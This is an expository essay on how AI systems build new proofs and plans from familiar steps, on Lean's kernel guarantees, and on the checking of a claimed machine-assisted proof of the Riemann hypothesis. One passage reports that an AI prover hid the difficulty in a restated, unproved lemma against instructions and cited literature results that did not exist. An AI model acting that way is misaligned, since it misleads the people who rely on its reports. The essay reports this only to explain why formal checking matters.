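# Mechanically checkable and uncheckable composition of novel results

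## Novel results made from familiar steps

A mathematical proof, a computer program and a plan of action are all sequences of steps. Usually every step is already known, but the sequence can be new. A proof applies rules of inference that students learn in their first year, and a program combines instructions that its language already has. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many such sequences, including some that specialists had wanted but not found, and people have to decide which to rely on.

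A *composite* is a result, such as a proof, program, design or plan, made by joining many steps. A *step* is a single inference, instruction or action within it. *Recombination* means making a new composite from steps that are each already familiar. A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished composite regardless of how it was found. For example, anyone can check that 391 is 17 times 23 by multiplying, whether the factors came from a long calculation, a lucky guess or a machine. Checking a composite is often far easier than finding it.

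### Counting the composites

Suppose that a composite has 50 steps, and that at each step a competent person would think of 20 ordinary options. There are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to take the first two steps, and $20^{50}$, or about $10^{65}$, ways to take all 50. If ten billion people had each looked at one composite per second since the Big Bang, they would have seen fewer than $10^{28}$ of them. Nobody has therefore seen more than a tiny fraction of these composites, even though each step is ordinary. A deck of 60 familiar cards likewise has about as many orderings as the observable universe has atoms, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* points out.

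Real steps do not combine so freely. The options at one point in a proof depend on what came before, and most random strings of valid inferences produce no useful result. But even if only one sequence in $10^{30}$ made sense, $10^{35}$ sensible ones would remain.

The same arithmetic applies to probabilities. If someone picks among the 20 options with equal chances, each step has probability 1/20, while any one composite has probability $20^{-50}$, or about $10^{-65}$. Forbidding every step that a person would be unlikely to take is therefore not a reliable way to keep an AI system on familiar ground. If $p$ is the lowest probability that such a rule allows for a step, given the steps before it, the rule guarantees only that a sequence of $n$ steps has probability at least $p^n$. Raising $p$ from 1/20 to 1/2 raises this minimum to about $10^{-15}$ for 50 steps, but for 300 steps it is still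 below $10^{-90}$. Even $p = 1/2$ is a severe rule, since it never leaves more than two options open. A rule strict enough to work at every length would force the system to choose the most usual continuation every time.

A composite can be improbable without being strange. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, yet one shuffled deck looks much like another. The counting supports only the conclusion that limiting how unusual each step may be does not keep the whole within what people have seen. Whether the whole also behaves unlike anything people have seen depends on how someone picked it from the possible composites. Strong selection for one property can pick out exactly the rare composites that do.

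### The zeros of the zeta function

A result from August 2026 is an example of recombination in research mathematics. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number as input, and the inputs at which it equals zero carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are easy to locate. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859, is that all the others, the "nontrivial" zeros, have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line, the critical line.

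For more than a century, number theorists worked on the weaker question of what share of the zeros they could prove to be on the line. Lamzouri (2026) recounts the progress in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros...*. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie there, and Selberg showed in 1942 that they make up a positive proportion of all the zeros. Levinson raised the proven share above one third in 1974, and Conrey raised it above two fifths in 1989. It had risen only to about 5/12, or 41.6%, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

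Most of the parts had been in print for years. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, set out the model's argument and say where each part comes from:

- Weil's explicit formula turns sums over zeros into sums over primes, so that a calculation with primes can yield facts about zeros.
- Montgomery used a calculation of this kind in 1973 to show that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that no two coincide at the same point. He had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to do it.
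- Aryan, and then Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, proved the formulas behind Montgomery's argument without the assumption. One obstacle remained. Montgomery's last move needs the terms of a certain sum to be positive, and zeros off the line can make them negative.
- Bombieri observed in 2000 that, in finite pieces of an expression due to Weil, each pair of zeros off the line shows up as one negative direction.

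The model's argument joins these with some standard linear algebra. It packs the zeros in a given range, $N$ of them, into one large symmetric matrix. Each zero on the critical line contributes a piece with a single positive direction, and each pair off the line contributes a piece with one positive and one negative direction. Two totals are then within reach. The trace of the matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is about $N$. The sum of the squares of all its entries is about $4N/3$, which is where the primes and Montgomery's calculation come in. An inequality about matrices of this shape does the rest:

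$$\text{simple zeros on the line} \;\geq\; 4N - 2N - \tfrac{4}{3}N \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}N.$$

The $4N$ is four times the trace, and the $2N$ comes from counting the zeros on and off the line against the total of $N$. The result holds up to an error that becomes negligible as the range moves higher. A better choice of test function lowers 4/3 to about 1.3275, which gives the 67.2%.

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to supply one. Alpöge and Furman know of no earlier work that uses the positive directions together with the sum of squares. The matrix inequality was also new, but its proof takes half a page and uses a classical inequality of von Neumann's and the fact that squares are never negative. What counts as a familiar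 step depends on how finely one divides the argument. It can be described as known parts plus one original lemma, but that lemma is itself made of familiar steps. Under either description, the originality lay in seeing that these things fit together.

The search was wasteful, as expected given the size of the space. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. A first session produced more than six hundred approaches and no partial proof. In the second, a coordinating instance of the model launched about sixty others with separate briefs. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* credits two of them with the core ideas and lists thirty as attempts on the hypothesis that led to nothing used in the paper. The first of the two successful instances was told to bound the number of negative directions. That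 bound turned out to be vacuous, but counting the positive directions instead gave one half, and the second instance found the inequality that raised this to two thirds.

Alpöge and Furman, mathematicians at Anthropic, then checked the argument by hand. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, read the manuscript. Anthropic also published a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing proofs that a computer can check.

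Lamzouri found a simpler proof within about a month. He calls the original technically intricate and says its main mechanism is "not immediately transparent". In an interview for Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis still led to a breakthrough*, he compared it to big machines pulling a treasure out of an archaeological site, where human diggers would go slowly because they want to know how it came to be there. So mathematicians could be confident that the argument was right before they clearly understood why it worked. His proof is also a reason not to oversell the case, since it shows that a person could reach the bound, although nobody had done so before. The bound was soon overtaken by a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies as correct.

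### A short proof and a short plan

Here is Euclid's argument that the primes never run out.

1. Take any finite list of primes.
2. Multiply them all together and add 1. Call the result $M$.
3. Dividing $M$ by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so no prime on the list divides $M$.
4. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so some prime divides $M$.
5. That prime is missing from the list. Hence no finite list contains every prime.

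And here, in outline, is a plan that the sugar industry of Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, followed in 1935.

1. Beetles are damaging the sugar cane.
2. Cane toads are large and eat great quantities of insects.
3. Growers in Puerto Rico and Hawai'i have already put these toads in their cane fields.
4. Bring toads from Hawai'i, breed them, and release the young in Queensland.
5. The toads will eat the beetles, and the harvest will improve.

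Someone who understands every line of the proof knows that its conclusion is true of every list, including lists longer than anyone will ever write down, and no later discovery about the world could overturn it. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues could follow a proof from a Google AI system "line by line", and they also saw from it how a more general argument should go.

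Someone who understands every line of the plan knows what the planners meant to do and why they expected it to work, but the results could only be learned from what happened in Australia. According to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, the planners shipped 101 toads from Hawai'i and released thousands of their offspring along the Queensland coast. In *A famous failure*, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown examined the sugar records and found no significant rise in production afterwards. A possible reason is that the toads also ate native predators of the beetles, in which case line 2 was true but worked against line 5.

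Meanwhile the toads spread, and they now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres. They poison the large predators that eat frogs. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports that populations of one lizard, the yellow-spotted monitor, fell by more than 90%. Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* reports that the first survey of the damage to native animals appeared in 1975, forty years after the release.

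Plans of this shape sometimes succeed. Eastern Australia also had a plague of prickly pear, and the imported moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* brought the cactus under control. *Unsuccessful introduced biocontrol agents can act as pollinators of invasive weeds* contrasts this success with the toad disaster. The two plans read much the same, with a moth in place of the toad and a cactus in place of the beetle, so a reader could have understood the lines of both without knowing which plan to approve.

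A strict reader could fairly object that line 5 of the toad plan was only a hope, and that a careful check would have rejected it. Line 5 of the proof follows from the lines above it whatever else is true, while line 5 of the plan follows only if nothing else of importance changes. The toads must leave the beetles' other enemies alone, for example, and must be able to reach the beetles. The planners could have added each such condition as a further line and tested it, but the list has no natural end, and experts cannot reliably supply the missing entries. In *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, Shine and Phillips count later attempts to predict where the toads would go and what they would do there among the failures of science. An *open world* is a setting like this one, where nobody can list all the relevant facts and effects in advance.

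AI systems can recombine steps in either setting. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of the recent discoveries so far have come where verification is relatively fast, and gives mathematics as its main example. A system that recombines steps better than any person will be able to produce plans as readily as proofs, and every line of those plans may be clear. When does checking each part show that the whole is sound, and where can people safely accept what such a system puts together?

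## How checking each step certifies a whole proof

Checking each part of a Lean proof shows that the whole proof is sound. This follows from a short mathematical argument that starts with how Lean represents proofs.

### Proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean is a *term*, and each term has a *type*, which specifies what kind of thing it is. The number 7 has the type "natural number" (a whole number from 0 upwards). A function that turns one natural number into another has the type "natural number → natural number". Statements are also types. For example, the terms of the type "49 is odd" are the proofs that 49 is odd. Lean's official textbook describes proving a statement $p$ as exhibiting a term of type $p$.

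Write $a : A$ for "$a$ has type $A$". A proof of "if $A$ then $B$" is a function that turns any proof of $A$ into a proof of $B$, so its type is $A \to B$. The *application rule* covers the use of such a function:

$$\text{if } f : A \to B \text{ and } a : A, \text{ then } f\,a : B.$$

This rule stops anyone from giving a function on numbers the wrong kind of input. When applied to statements, it is the inference rule modus ponens, which lets us conclude "$B$" from "if $A$ then $B$" and "$A$". *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives the complete Lean proof of modus ponens as `fun f p => f p`, a function that takes $f$ and $p$ and applies $f$ to $p$.

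The *abstraction rule* works in the opposite direction. If we can build a term of type $B$ by assuming $x : A$, then the function taking $x$ to that term has type $A \to B$. Mathematicians do the same when they prove "if $A$ then $B$" by assuming $A$ and deriving $B$. Likewise, a proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number $n$ and returns a proof for $n$, so applying it to 7 gives a proof about 7. Beyond functions, The Lean Language Reference's *The Type System* lists variables, local definitions and various constants, including the constructors that build data such as numbers and pairs.

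The *kernel* is the small program inside Lean that enforces these rules. It takes a term and a statement, works out the term's type from the innermost parts outwards, and compares the result with the statement.

Users rarely write large terms by hand. They write *tactics*, commands such as "split this into cases" or "simplify both sides", and each tactic runs a program that assembles part of the term. These programs and the rest of Lean's machinery are much larger than the kernel. VIASM (2026), the notes of a mini-course in Hanoi, puts them at tens of thousands of lines and explains that they may all have bugs without endangering soundness. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. This design is usually called the de Bruijn criterion, which *What is the kernel?* explains as the requirement that a proof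 assistant produce proofs in a language so simple that a small, separate program can check them. A language model that writes tactics is also untrusted automation, and the kernel checks its terms like any others.

### From valid steps to a valid whole

The kernel reaches a term's type by a series of rule applications, called a derivation. We can argue by induction on the number of steps that if a derivation ends with a proof of a statement, and the hypotheses and axioms it used are true, then the statement is true.

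1. The shortest derivations have one step, which cites a hypothesis or an axiom. Their conclusions are true by supposition.
2. Now take a longer derivation, and suppose that the claim holds for all shorter ones. Its last step uses one of the kernel's rules.
3. If that rule is application, the step joined a proof of "if $A$ then $B$" to a proof of $A$. Both have shorter derivations, so both statements are true. Hence $B$ is true.
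4. If the rule is abstraction, a shorter derivation reached $B$ with $A$ as an extra hypothesis. So $B$ is true whenever $A$ is, and that is what "if $A$ then $B$" means.
5. Each of the remaining rules needs a similar check. Once all the rules have passed, the claim holds for derivations of every length.

People check each rule once, when they design or study the system, and every later proof can rely on that check, whatever its length. A proof in ordinary prose is more likely to contain an error the longer it gets. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a proof of 1,000 steps would be free of errors only about 37% of the time.

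Because the same few rules govern every line of a formal proof, the proof can grow far beyond what anyone will read. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. He contrasts it with Anthropic's machine-written formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, which took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean.

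Mathematicians have to work outside the kernel to settle whether the rules themselves preserve truth. They do this by translating Lean's type theory into set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Mario Carneiro proved that an earlier version of Lean is consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved from its rules, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent together with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that two features added in Lean 4 change the theory enough that this proof no longer applies directly. Some assumption will always remain, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The induction also assumes that the kernel has no bugs and that the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

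### The square of an odd number

The theorem that 7 is odd illustrates how the kernel checks a proof. A number $n$ is odd if there is a natural number $k$ with $n = 2k + 1$. In Lean, a proof that something exists is a pair: an example, called the *witness*, and a proof that the example works. So one proof that 7 is odd is the number 3 paired with a proof that $7 = 2 \cdot 3 + 1$.

The theorem is that if $n$ is odd, then $n^2$ is odd. Its proof must be a function that takes a number $n$ and a pair showing that $n$ is odd, and returns a pair showing that $n^2$ is odd. The algebra supplies what it should return:

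$$n^2 = (2k+1)^2 = 4k^2 + 4k + 1 = 2(2k^2 + 2k) + 1.$$

The new witness is $2k^2 + 2k$. A tactic uses library facts such as the distributive law to build a term $e$ that proves $n^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$. The kernel then does the following.

1. It takes $n$, $k$ and a proof of $n = 2k+1$ as hypotheses.
2. It confirms that $2k^2 + 2k$ is a natural number, since sums and products of natural numbers are natural numbers.
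3. It puts this witness into the definition of "odd". The second half of the pair must now be a proof of $n^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$.
4. It works out the type of $e$, rule by rule, and finds the required equation.
5. It applies the abstraction rule to turn the hypotheses into inputs. The type of the whole term is now "for every $n$, if $n$ is odd then $n^2$ is odd", which matches the theorem, and the kernel accepts.

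Suppose that the author had slipped and offered $2k^2 + k$ as the witness. In step 3 the second half of the pair would have to prove

$$n^2 = 2(2k^2 + k) + 1 = 4k^2 + 2k + 1.$$

The term $e$ proves a different equation, so the kernel reports a type mismatch. No replacement for $e$ would help, because the required equation does not always hold. When $k = 1$, $n^2$ is 9 and the right-hand side is 7. The two sides agree only when $k = 0$, which gives $n = 1$, so testing that case alone would not have revealed the slip.

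The kernel could reject the term without finding the counterexample $k = 1$, because the term lacked the required type. A rejection therefore means that the term does not prove the statement, but the statement may still be true, as it is here.

### Why lemmas compose

Once the kernel has accepted this theorem, other proofs can use it. The number 7 is odd, so applying the theorem gives a proof that 49 is odd, and applying it again gives a proof that 2,401 is odd. Each time, the kernel looks up the theorem's type and uses the application rule, without rechecking the algebra with $k$. This keeps large proofs manageable because, as *Lecture 4* explains, they do not expand into one giant term.

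A lemma is a theorem used as a step towards another, and later steps can use only its statement. Lean even treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A later theorem can therefore use a lemma in the same way whether a person proved it in three lines or a machine proved it in three hundred thousand. Hales gives the example of a machine-written formal proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions, which was pruned from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. A theorem that cited the result would have needed no changes after the pruning.

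Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, relies on this property. According to Hales, it holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can use any of them without reproving it. Anyone who cites a theorem must supply every hypothesis in its statement, including conditions such as "$n$ is not zero" that are easy to forget when citing from memory.

Unlike a lemma's proof, a definition still matters after the lemma has been checked. The kernel expands the definition of "odd" whenever it needs to, and changing that definition would change what every theorem about odd numbers means. Later proofs therefore rely on both a lemma's statement and the definitions in it. To know what a theorem claims, a reader must read its statement and those definitions, but not its proof.

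A lemma affects a proof only through its statement, whereas the Queensland planners could not use the toads' appetite for insects without also getting everything else that toads do.

### What the guarantee depends on

Three conditions make this possible, and formal mathematics meets all of them by construction.

The rules are fixed. Checking whether a step is an instance of the application rule means comparing symbols, and every user gets the same answer every time. There is no comparable list of rules for deciding when "toads eat insects" permits the conclusion "toads will reduce this beetle".

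Every hypothesis of a Lean theorem appears explicitly in its type, and Lean can list the axioms that its proof uses. If an author assumed that $n$ is positive without stating it, the proof would be missing a term, and the author would have to prove that $n$ is positive or add it to the statement as a hypothesis.

And the truth of the conclusion does not depend on circumstances that nobody stated. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. If $B$ follows from a collection of premises $\Gamma$, it still follows when someone adds another premise $C$:

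$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash B, \text{ then } \Gamma, C \vdash B.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "there is a derivation of". Monotonicity holds because adding premises leaves the old derivation in place, with every step still valid. Ordinary reasoning about the world is not monotonic. A sensible person who knows that toads eat beetles and that there will be many toads expects fewer beetles. If that person then learns that the toads also eat the beetles' enemies, they drop the expectation, even though both original premises are still true.

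If the planners had written the missing conditions into the toad plan as premises, a kernel could have certified that the plan's conclusion followed from its premises. Someone would still have had to find out whether the conditions held in Queensland.

### Finding a proof and checking one

The argument so far does not help anyone find a proof, and no general method can decide whether one exists. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose that some program $D$ could decide which statements have proofs. Given any program $P$, we could run $D$ on the statement "$P$ halts". If $P$ halts, the statement has a proof, since a full record of the run is one. If $P$ never halts, the statement is false, so sound rules do not prove it. We could therefore use $D$ to decide whether any program halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.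 So no such $D$ exists for Lean or for any other sound system rich enough to describe programs.

A computer could eventually find a proof of any provable statement by running through all possible texts, shortest first, and giving each one to the kernel. But with 50 symbols there are about $10^{170}$ texts of length 100, and if the statement has no proof, the search never ends. Checking a given proof requires only a pass through its steps.

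Factoring shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. Is 8051 a prime number? Someone who tries the primes in order finds that the first 22 of them, from 2 to 79, all fail. The next one succeeds:

$$8051 = 83 \times 97.$$

This equation is a *certificate*, a piece of information that makes a claim easy to check. One multiplication confirms it. Each extra digit roughly triples the number of candidates for this kind of trial division but makes the multiplication only slightly longer, so the gap between finding and checking widens. A proof in Lean is likewise a certificate for its theorem.

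Checking can be slow, however, because a certificate can be enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ share a colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and any laptop can quickly check a list of their colours to confirm it. The proof that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be coloured this way took up about 200 terabytes. A single example is often enough to prove that something exists, but proving that it doesn't may require ruling out a vast number of cases.

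A short proof can also be slow to check. The kernel accepts some equations by computing both sides, so checking a one-line proof that a calculation gives 0 can require running the whole calculation. If the calculation takes a year, so does the check. This is inconvenient, but it doesn't risk accepting a false proof, because the kernel accepts a proof only after the check finishes.

In practice, finding a proof usually takes much longer than checking it. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a language model writes Lean proofs and revises them after errors. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which are drawn from a university mathematics competition. Generating text with the model took 86% of the run time and checking with Lean took 9%, even though the service also has to check the many failed attempts.

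### AlphaProof Nexus

A system can use this difference by letting an unreliable model search for proofs and relying on the kernel to check them. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Google DeepMind, called AlphaProof Nexus, and tried it on unsolved problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Its basic version works as follows.

1. A user supplies a Lean file with the statement of a theorem. In place of the proof stands the word `sorry`, which Lean accepts for the time being as a gap.
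2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinks about the problem and edits the file. It may add lemmas and leave smaller gaps of its own, but it may not change the theorem.
3. Lean processes the file after each edit. Any error message goes back to the model and guides its next edit.
4. At the end of a session, a separate tool checks that the theorem is still the original one and that the proof brings in no forbidden axioms.
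5. If the file passes and has no gaps, the search is over. If gaps remain, the model writes a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

Many copies of this loop run independently. The full version adds AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that tries to prove or disprove the smaller gaps, and a shared pool of unfinished proofs. The search has to pick out promising attempts from this pool, but the kernel doesn't measure how close an unfinished proof is to being complete. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares the unfinished proofs and ranks them by how plausible, clear and original they seem. A bad ranking wastes computing time, but it cannot turn a false statement into a theorem, because the finished proof still has to pass the check.

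The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left a long list of open problems. The team ran the full version on all 353 that had a Lean statement at the time. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years. One of the two was to find an infinite set of whole numbers that is not too sparse and in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The system built the set out of widely separated blocks. Its proof again recombines familiar parts, namely the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool for meeting several conditions on remainders at once, and known facts about sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers.

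Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but that is the cost of solving a problem already known to be within reach. They acknowledge that running the system on all 353 problems was expensive. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Failed attempts probably cost more than $300 each, because the search stopped working on a problem only after 3,000 sessions.

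When the team retried the nine solved problems with the basic version, it solved them all. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on most of the others. The team attributes the basic version's success to better language models and feedback from Lean.

Nexus did better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated 492 open conjectures into Lean, and Nexus proved 44 (9%) that reviewers judged to be correctly translated and new. Later models have outperformed it. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models, with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them by proof or disproof. The paper cites the Nexus team as saying that Nexus cost roughly $10 per settled conjecture.

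AI models still solve few harder problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult Erdős problems that were all open in August 2026, and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom object that announcements of AI proofs tend to give "a numerator without a denominator". The Nexus study is useful partly because it gives both.

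The failed attempts show why the final check matters. In a sample of them, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. It also left lemmas unproved and described them as established results in the literature, but people who looked for these results found that they did not exist. A trusting reader of a prose proof might accept such a lemma as an ordinary citation, but in Lean it remained a gap, so the attempt did not count as a proof. The attempts on the 344 unsolved problems used money and computing time but added no false theorems to mathematics.

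## The Riemann hypothesis proof and what a passed check leaves to trust

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had written up the two-thirds result, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as Lean code, with no paper. Volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the proof even though nobody could explain it from end to end.

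Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Alpöge chose not to publish it, and wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Anyone who accepts the theorem today therefore relies on the Lean check.

### The argument in outline

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) describes the hard part of the proof as an upper bound on a weighted count of the primes. The count minus its predicted size stays below a bound only slightly larger than $\sqrt{x}$ for every $x$ in certain very long ranges, which begin as far out as one likes. A zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict that bound, so no such zero exists. If $s$ is a nontrivial zero, then $1-s$ is too, so a nontrivial zero to the left of the critical line would have a partner to the right.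 All the nontrivial zeros must therefore lie on the line.

The proof reaches the bound using theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Specialists know theta lifts well. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of joining them into a chain whose length grows like the square root of the sum's length, so a sum over the first million numbers would need a chain of roughly a thousand lifts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

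### Six days of checks

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains a timed log of the checks Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the release, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
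| 19:05 | Run nanoda, an independent kernel in the language Rust, on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency, on the exported proof | Accepted after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Use con-leche to compare the theorems with the intended statements | All five match |
| about 21:55 | Run lean4lean, another kernel, on every file | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |

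The exported proof is a list of definitions, statements and proof terms, about 62 gigabytes in all. It contains no tactics or other programs, so nothing in it can interfere with the checker.

Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the compilation, the kernel replay and the nanoda run, and listed the axioms the theorems depend on. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all four checks finished without errors on 21 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof that day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file.

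When Sutherland updated his log on the first evening, two slow runs were still checking the whole export, one with Lean's default kernel and the other with its "paranoid" kernel. Both kernels use a single processor thread. The paranoid kernel stops if the computer's memory becomes corrupted, whereas an ordinary program might silently give a wrong answer. The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that neither run had produced a result by the morning of the 22nd.

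This discrepancy soon mattered much less. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the short version, including the default and paranoid ones, and on 26 November all six had accepted it after five hours. Sutherland's runs gave the same result. A theorem needs only one valid proof, so the slow runs on the original are no longer needed to establish the Riemann hypothesis.

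In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions for judging such a claim. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? The joint statement answers them in order.

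### Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis?

The formal statement in Mathlib takes one line. In ordinary notation, it states that for every complex number $s$,

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The negative even numbers are the zeros that are easy to locate. Without the clause that excludes them, $s=-2$ would be a counterexample to the statement.

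The condition $s \neq 1$ was added later. The zeta function has no value at 1, because it grows without limit nearby. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built this part of Mathlib, described the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* retells their account of how Loeffler first announced the formal statement without the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the Lean statement would have been trivially false. The value is not 0, so the condition changes nothing, but nobody had checked that when Loeffler announced the statement.

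Two facts make a misstatement unlikely here. Mathlib's authors wrote the definition before the proof existed, so nobody shaped it to suit the proof, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it. There is also a test that doesn't depend on reading the definition of zeta at all. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which concerns the sum $\sigma(n)$ of the divisors of a whole number:

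$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log \log n \quad \text{for every } n > 5040,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization and obtained this inequality as a checked theorem. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can look at a statement about divisors and logarithms instead.

The other four theorems need more care because their wording comes from Alpöge's release itself. One restates the Riemann hypothesis. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and govern the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Artificial Wasteland examined the four statements clause by clause and found that a strict inequality in two of them excludes actual zeros. Some L-functions have a column of zeros with real part 0, so one of the statements would have been false if it had said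 "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0". In total, a reader has to check about twenty lines, plus the definitions they use.

A small slip can ruin a formal statement. Buzzard gives a two-line definition of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is more dangerous, because the easy one may have a proof, which every kernel will rightly accept.

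Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but not the one people have in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of some 290 formalized results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

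Some theorems have statements too long to check by eye. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification, and the statement it proves relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that they are right. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. For other theorems, a proof would not reveal an error that made the statement weaker.

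Physics adds a further gap between what people mean and what they write down. If someone wrote a Lean proof that a physical theory, such as the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, the kernel could confirm that some object satisfies a list of formal conditions. Only people who know the subject could judge whether those conditions describe that theory.

### Does the code compile?

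The Riemann proof passed its check many times, but only people with large computers could run the check. Sutherland advises having roughly 100 gigabytes of memory even to check the finished export. Buzzard's own machine had already run out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

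Compiling a Lean file is also riskier than reading it, because the file can contain programs that run during compilation and could, in theory, delete the user's files. Buzzard therefore worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. For the Riemann proof, volunteers did a second build in a sandbox without network access, and Maier reports that it produced exactly the same export as the first.

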